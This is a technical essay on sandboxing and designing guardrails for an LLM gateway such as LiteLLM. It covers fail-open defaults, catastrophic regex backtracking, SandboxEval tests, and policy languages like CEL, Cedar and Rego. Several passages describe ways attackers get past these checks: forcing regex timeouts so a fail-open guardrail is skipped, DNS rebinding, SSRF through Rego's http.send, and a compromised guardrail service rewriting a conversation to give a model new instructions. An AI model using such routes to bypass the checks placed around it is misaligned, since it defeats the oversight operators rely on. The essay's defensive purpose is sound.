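If a gateway handles a million messages a day and one check in a thousand fails, failing closed blocks 1,000 messages a day, nearly all of them harmless. Failing open lets those messages through unchecked, and if one in 500 contains a social security number, about two numbers a day reach the provider. Many companies would accept those leaks to avoid complaints about the blocked messages.

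That calculation assumes that failures are random, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. An attacker who finds text that makes the guardrail's regular expression run too long can add it to every message. If the gateway fails open, this lets the attacker bypass the guardrail. If it fails closed, the attacker blocks only their own messages, unless they send enough to occupy all the workers. Limiting how many workers one key can use at a time would help prevent that.

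Blocking is therefore the better default for a guardrail that protects secrets or stops dangerous actions. Allowing makes sense for one that only records things, such as mentions of a competitor, where an outage would do more harm than a gap in the statistics. If the failure is clearly the gateway's own, such as a worker that never started, the gateway can retry once with a new worker before blocking anything. A guardrail that fails open needs an alarm, because users won't complain about skipped checks.

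### Requests to other services

Some guardrails need to contact another service, which a worker without network access can't do. The gateway can make the request instead. The worker sends the gateway the text to check, and the gateway forwards it to a service the administrator has chosen and returns the answer. This also keeps the service's API key out of the guardrail. In LiteLLM's example, the key is in the submitted code, so anyone who can read the guardrail can read the key.

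LiteLLM's HTTP helpers return an error for requests to private addresses, the machine itself, and cloud metadata addresses such as `169.254.169.254`. Attackers often target that address because many cloud machines can fetch temporary credentials from it. Code that escaped LiteLLM's in-process sandbox could bypass the helpers and make requests directly. In a worker without network access, it would still have to use the helpers after escaping.

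An attacker who controls a domain can also point it to a public address when the gateway checks it, then to an internal one before the connection opens. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses that address from then on.

An approved public service can still carry data to the wrong person. Wang and Zheng note that permission to contact a model provider's address also covers hostile endpoints at the same address. Sandlock can restrict requests by method, host and path, but for encrypted traffic the confined program has to accept Sandlock's certificate. A gateway that makes the requests itself doesn't need to intercept them. It can use a fixed address and the company's own account, and insert only the text to check.

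Reducing what a guardrail may send also limits how much it can leak. If a bank's guardrail only needs to look up account numbers, the gateway can restrict each lookup to exactly ten digits. A hostile guardrail could still encode stolen data in those digits, but they hold only about 33 bits, or roughly four characters, per lookup. Free text sent to a moderation service has no such limit, so the operator has to trust that service with the messages.

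### Testing the environment with SandboxEval

An operator who has set up all these restrictions still needs to test them. Rabin and colleagues wrote SandboxEval for this, with 51 small Python tests that try things hostile code might do. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 try to change files or their permissions, eight try to contact the outside world, and seven try dangerous operations such as gaining root access or shutting down the machine.

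The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in a container under an ordinary account, with gVisor, resource limits, a read-only copy of its data and almost no network access. For the riskier tests, the researchers checked whether the code had the necessary permissions instead of letting it do the damage. Dyff blocked all seven dangerous operations and every attempt at communication, including email and the domain-name lookups that an attacker can use to smuggle out data. On a researcher's laptop without a sandbox, every attempt at communication succeeded, and so did the tests for shutting down or restarting the machine.

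The most useful test result was that Dyff's container, in an otherwise careful setup, had environment variables that included keys and network addresses. The team had to review whether the code needed them. gVisor can't prevent this exposure, because the platform itself passed the variables to the container. The same thing could easily happen in a gateway that starts its workers with a copy of its own environment.

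SandboxEval tests what ordinary code may do and doesn't try to exploit bugs in gVisor or the kernel, so a good result shows only that the configuration works as intended. Its scoring can also make an environment look safer than it is, because a test counts as denied whenever it doesn't produce the expected result, even if the cause is a missing library or a bug in the test. Running the same tests outside the sandbox, as the researchers did on the laptop for the communication tests, helps to catch these errors.

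A gateway's operator can do something similar by putting a made-up secret in the gateway's environment and configuration file, then submitting a guardrail that looks for it. The guardrail should run with the language restrictions turned off, since the purpose is to test the process isolation. The test is worth repeating after each upgrade, because a new version may change the account, files or variables that a worker receives.

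## Guardrail rules that need no general-purpose code

An isolated worker can run whatever Python an administrator submits, but few of the guardrails in LiteLLM's documentation need a programming language. If a gateway accepts rules instead of programs, the escapes described so far mostly won't work, because the rule's author cannot run Python.

### Seven examples, sorted

The documentation for LiteLLM's custom-code guardrail includes seven worked examples. Most are fixed rules in which the author chooses what to look for, whether to check requests or responses, and what to do when there is a match.

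| Example | What it does | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social security numbers | Blocks text matching a pattern | Fixed rule |
| Email addresses | Replaces text matching a pattern | Fixed rule |
| Database commands | Blocks SQL code in requests | Fixed rule |
| JSON answers | Blocks answers that lack required fields | Fixed rule |
| Web addresses | Blocks answers with invalid addresses | Fixed rule |
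| Combined checks | Replaces two kinds of number, blocks SQL in requests | Several fixed rules, or a small expression language |
| Moderation | Asks another company's service | Outside service |

The combined example is a borderline case, since a gateway that can run several rules on one message could handle it without any language. An expression language becomes worthwhile when conditions interact, for example if only the database team may send SQL. Documentation examples are probably simpler than the guardrails companies write for themselves, so the share among real guardrails is likely lower than five out of seven.

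### The social security check as data

As a fixed rule, the social security guardrail might look like this:

```yaml
name: block-ssn
applies_to: request
pattern: '\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}'
action: block
```

The gateway's evaluator, the code that applies such rules, can be very short:

```python
import re

def run_rule(rule, texts):
    if rule["action"] not in ("block", "flag"):
        raise ValueError("unknown action")
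    for text in texts:
        if re.search(rule["pattern"], text):
            return rule["action"]
    return "allow"
```

The evaluator can only search text and return one of three words. If someone submits `open("keys.txt")` as the pattern, the evaluator searches the messages for that pattern and opens no file. Splitting a forbidden name into string fragments doesn't help an attacker either, because the evaluator never joins the pieces or uses the result as a name.

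A rule that only matches a pattern can't exempt the payroll department, count how often a user has broken it, or find out whether a number belongs to a real person. Its author can still do some damage by writing a pattern that matches every message, which blocks all traffic, or one that takes a very long time to run.

### Reading configuration without running it

The gateway first has to turn the rule's text into a dictionary, and this is the step where Guardrails AI used `eval`. Python has a safer function for the purpose, `ast.literal_eval`. It parses the text into a syntax tree and accepts only literals, meaning values written out in full, such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries. Function calls and variable names cause an error:

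```python
import ast

ast.literal_eval("3, 4")              # (3, 4)
ast.literal_eval('len("abc"), 4')     # ValueError
ast.literal_eval('"sal" + "ary"')     # ValueError
```

`eval` would have called `len` in the second line. `literal_eval` cannot call functions, so nobody has to maintain a list of dangerous ones.

`ast.literal_eval` does not protect the gateway from running out of resources. Python's documentation used to call the function safe but now warns against using it on untrusted data, because a fairly small input, such as thousands of nested brackets, can exhaust memory or crash the process. A gateway that uses it should limit the length of the text before parsing and ideally parse in a separate process with a memory limit.

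For a new format, JSON is a better choice because its parser doesn't have to handle Python's grammar. JSON input also needs a length limit. YAML needs more care, because the usual Python library has an unsafe mode in which a file can create arbitrary Python objects. If a setting should be a whole number, `int(text)` is enough. The gateway still has to check the values whichever parser it uses, because valid JSON can contain an invalid setting, such as a maximum length of -5.

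### Patterns that take too long

Python matches regular expressions by backtracking, which means that when one way of matching fails, it goes back and tries another. Some patterns can match the same text in an enormous number of ways. The textbook example is `^(a+)+$`, which matches one or more groups, each made of one or more a's. If the text is thirty a's followed by a b, no match exists, but Python tries every way to divide the a's into groups before it fails. There are 2^29 ways to divide all thirty, more than 500 million, and each extra a doubles the number.

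Nobody writes that pattern on purpose in a guardrail, but milder cases are easy to miss. LiteLLM's example for email addresses looks for a run of letters, digits and a few symbols, followed by an @ sign. Given 100,000 letters with no @ sign, a backtracking matcher reads to the end, fails, and starts again from the next letter, which adds up to about 5 billion steps. Anyone who can send a message can trigger this, even though the rule's author has done nothing wrong.

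The social security pattern doesn't have this problem because it reads at most eleven characters from any starting point. Limiting message length would help with the email pattern but not much with `^(a+)+$`, which is already slow at thirty characters.

Google's RE2 library avoids backtracking. It reads the text once and tracks every position in the pattern that could still lead to a match, so the matching time grows at most in proportion to the length of the pattern times the length of the text. RE2 lacks a few features, such as requiring the same word to appear twice, but few guardrails would need them. A gateway that accepts patterns from users should therefore probably use RE2 or a similar library.

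### Three languages that are meant to finish

For rules with interacting conditions, a gateway can embed an existing policy language, a small language for making decisions inside a larger program. Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is the closest to what a guardrail needs. A CEL program is a single expression. This one blocks social security numbers except in messages from the payroll team:

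```
team != "payroll" && texts.exists(t, t.matches(r'\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}'))
```

The gateway supplies `team` and `texts` to the CEL expression and blocks the message if the result is true. It can evaluate the expression from Python with Python CEL, a package that wraps a Rust implementation of the language.

CEL's language definition, in the early edition that Debian distributes, lists "execution of untrusted expressions with reliable containment" as a main application. An expression only computes a result from its inputs. It can't loop forever because CEL replaces loops with macros such as `exists`, which test or transform each item in a finite list.

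An expression that is certain to finish may still take far too long. If an author nests thirty macros, each over a list of two items, CEL has to evaluate the innermost condition about a billion times. The language definition treats nested macros as an exception to the linear running time described in Google's summary of the project, and it suggests that applications limit or disable them.

Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, evaluates users' CEL rules inside the central server that handles its requests. According to Kubernetes, the server measures an expression's work in cost units, with a simple comparison counting as 1, and stops the expression when it exceeds its budget. pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2024), which documents one version of the code, lists a budget of a million units per expression, or roughly a tenth of a second. The same expression with the same data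 always uses the same number of units, whereas the time counted against LiteLLM's 30-second limit varies with how busy the server is. For some kinds of rule, Kubernetes also estimates the worst case when someone saves the rule, and rejects the rule if the estimate is too high. A gateway could not make such estimates reliably for arbitrary Python because of the halting problem.

Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, answers a narrower question: whether a given user may perform a given action on a given resource. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, give a grammar that has no regular expressions, so the gateway would have to search for the number itself and pass Cedar the result:

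```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.contains_ssn }
unless { principal in Team::"payroll" };
```

The first policy is necessary because Cedar denies anything that no policy permits. A `forbid` policy overrides any number of `permit` policies.

A guardrail written in Cedar could fail open unintentionally because, according to Cedar's security documentation, Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. If the gateway did not supply `contains_ssn`, Cedar would ignore the `forbid` policy, and the `permit` policy would let every message through. Cedar's validator catches misspelled or missing fields in advance, provided the developer has described the data in a schema and the gateway sends data that matches it.

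Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used policy engine. Styra's *rego_recursion_error* explains that Rego bans recursion and `while` loops because evaluation should be known to terminate. But Rego's built-in `http.send` function can make web requests.

| Language | Does evaluation end? | Outside access | What the host can add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEL | Yes, but nested macros can be very slow | None in the standard functions | Variables and functions |
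| Cedar | Yes | None | Data about users, resources and the request |
| Rego | Yes, by design | Web requests and address lookups, unless the host disables them | Data, and functions written in Go |

### What a host function gives back

Suppose the gateway's developers add a function `read_text` to CEL so that rules can load a list of forbidden words from a file. An administrator can then write `read_text("words.txt")`, but can also give the name of the gateway's configuration file. CEL's own lack of file access no longer protects the gateway's files. The developers should instead have the gateway read the word list and pass it to the rule as the variable `forbidden_words`, much as the shell passes `cat` an open file in Miller and Shapiro's example.

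CEL also allows computed keys such as `record["sal" + "ary"]`, so the host still has to leave salaries out of the record.

Minder, an open-source security tool, had a flaw of this kind because it let users write checks in Rego without restricting `http.send`. According to GitLab's *Minder does not sandbox http.send in Rego programs*, users could make the Minder server fetch pages for them, including pages behind a firewall that they could not reach themselves. This did not require escaping from Rego.

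Open Policy Agent's *HTTP* warns that policies must not use `http.send` to change anything in other systems, because OPA may reuse an earlier response instead of sending the request again. The warning is about reliability, and it would not stop a hostile policy from putting a user's prompt in a URL and requesting it.

A host can restrict these functions with an OPA capabilities file. According to Open Policy Agent's *Operations*, the file is an allow-list of built-in functions and can also list the hosts that `http.send` may contact. OPA applies the file when it checks or builds a policy, so a gateway would have to run that check on every submission. Open Policy Agent's *rego_type_error* notes that the Rego Playground, a public website for trying out policies, disables `http.send`.

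Some host functions are much safer than others. Open Policy Agent's *Extending OPA* shows how to add a function that looks up a GitHub repository. The policy supplies two names and the function always contacts GitHub, which is much safer than letting the policy supply the whole address. Kubernetes lets CEL rules check whether a user has permission to do something. The rule receives only the answer, not the rest of the permission data.

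An added function can also keep evaluation from ending, because the guarantee that evaluation ends covers only the language's own constructs. CEL's definition makes the application responsible for how much computation its added functions use.

### Bugs in the evaluator

A policy language's evaluator runs in the gateway's process, so a bug in it could be as serious as the `except*` flaw was for restricted Python.

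Cedar's developers have taken unusual care to prevent this. They wrote a model of the language in Lean, a proof-checking language, and proved properties of it, such as that a `forbid` policy always wins. The production version is written in Rust, restricted to the subset that rules out most memory errors. The developers run both versions on random inputs and compare the answers. Bugs could still exist in the Lean model or the Rust compiler, or appear only on inputs that the random tests miss, but no one has done nearly as much for CPython.

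Cedar is also small enough to analyse automatically. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a tool that translates policies into logical formulas for a solver to analyse. An administrator who rewrites a set of policies can use it to check whether the old and new versions decide every possible request the same way. If they don't, the tool produces a request on which they differ. Cutler and colleagues report that such checks take 75 milliseconds on average. By Rice's theorem, no tool could perform them for all Python guardrails.

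Even a small language is open to code injection. If a gateway builds a Cedar policy by pasting a team's name into a string, someone who controls the name can add Cedar code that permits everything. The injected code changes the policy's decisions but doesn't run on the server as general-purpose code. Cedar's documentation recommends templates, which insert the name as a value.

By comparison, `run_rule` above has seven lines, and most of what could go wrong in it is in the regular expression library.

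### Sending the text to another service

A remote guardrail runs on a different server. The gateway sends it the text and acts on its verdict. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* describes an interface that anyone can implement. The service receives the text in a web request and replies with one of three actions: `BLOCKED`, `NONE` (let the message through) or `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` (use the changed text in the service's reply).

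A remote guardrail can be written in any language and use any library. As with an isolated worker, hostile code in the remote service can still do harm through its replies. LiteLLM rejects a reply if the number of changed texts doesn't match the number it sent. But a service may instead return a rewritten list of chat messages, and if that list has a different length, LiteLLM replaces the entire conversation with it. A compromised service could therefore give a model new instructions.

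A guardrail service can receive more private data than it needs. Along with the text, LiteLLM sends any images, the tools available to the model, the full conversation, and the user's ID, email address, team and organisation. A service that looks for social security numbers needs only the text. When an outside company runs the service, that company sees everything the guardrail checks, including the data the organisation was trying to keep from the model provider.

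A remote check also takes time. With the settings in LiteLLM's example, a timeout of 5 seconds and one retry, a check can take 10 seconds before it fails. LiteLLM allows up to five retries, which would raise that to 30 seconds. Running the check alongside the model call avoids most of the ordinary delay. In LiteLLM's *HiddenLayer Guardrails*, the gateway sends the request to the model and to HiddenLayer at the same time and holds the answer until both have replied. If the check takes half a second and the model takes three seconds, the user waits three seconds instead of three and a half. However, as with any `during_call` check, the provider may already have the text by the time the check rejects it.

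The guardrail service can also go down. If the model and the guardrail service are each down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month, a gateway that fails closed could be unusable for up to 86 minutes a month. LiteLLM's generic interface and its PromptGuard integration fail closed by default, according to LiteLLM. The integration described in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* fails open by default, so an operator who uses several services has to check the default for each.

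Before Kubernetes adopted CEL, users who needed complicated checks had to run webhooks, separate services that the central server called. *KEP-2876*, the proposal to add CEL, argued that webhooks made such checks much harder to develop and operate. It considered CEL safe enough to run inside the server, partly because only privileged users could submit the rules. Kubernetes therefore relied on both a limited language and trusted authors, whereas LiteLLM's first live guardrails relied on trusted authors alone.

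According to LiteLLM's list of guardrails, developers can also register a remote guardrail for their own team, subject to an administrator's approval. The approval covers only the guardrail's address, since the developers can change the code behind it at any time. Such changes would be alarming if the code ran in the gateway's process, but here they affect only that team's messages, provided the gateway applies the guardrail to nobody else.

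### Checks that are easier in Python

Some rules are awkward in anything less than a full programming language. LiteLLM's combined example replaces every run of sixteen digits with "[CARD]", which also destroys order numbers and tracking codes. Real card numbers contain a check digit, and a few lines of Python can test it:

```python
def card_number_valid(number):
    digits = [int(d) for d in reversed(number)]
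    total = sum(digits[0::2])
    for d in digits[1::2]:
        total += 2 * d if d < 5 else 2 * d - 9
    return total % 10 == 0
```

Only one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes, so the test would remove about 90% of the false alarms. A regular expression short enough to read can't do this arithmetic. Standard CEL could do it only clumsily, because it has no function for summing a list.

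Rules that depend on earlier messages are harder still, because CEL and Cedar can't store anything between evaluations. The gateway can supply a count of violations, as it would for an isolated worker, but its developers have to anticipate the need. They might not anticipate a user who splits a social security number across two messages. A Python guardrail with some storage could handle this as soon as someone noticed the problem.

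Business rules also change often, and the people who write them are more likely to know Python than Rego. They can test a Python guardrail with the tools they already use and import libraries for dates, currencies or medical codes. The developers of a policy language have to add such features one at a time. Kubernetes developers have written CEL functions for quantities, IP addresses, standard text formats and software version numbers in various releases since 1.28, and they had to work out how much computation each could use.

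When a rule needs Python, the server's owner can install it as a file, as with LiteLLM's older custom guardrails, or the gateway can run it in an isolated worker. If the same Python code recurs in submitted guardrails, the gateway's developers can offer it to rule authors as a function. `card_number_valid` would be a good candidate because it takes a string of digits, returns true or false, and has no access to anything else.
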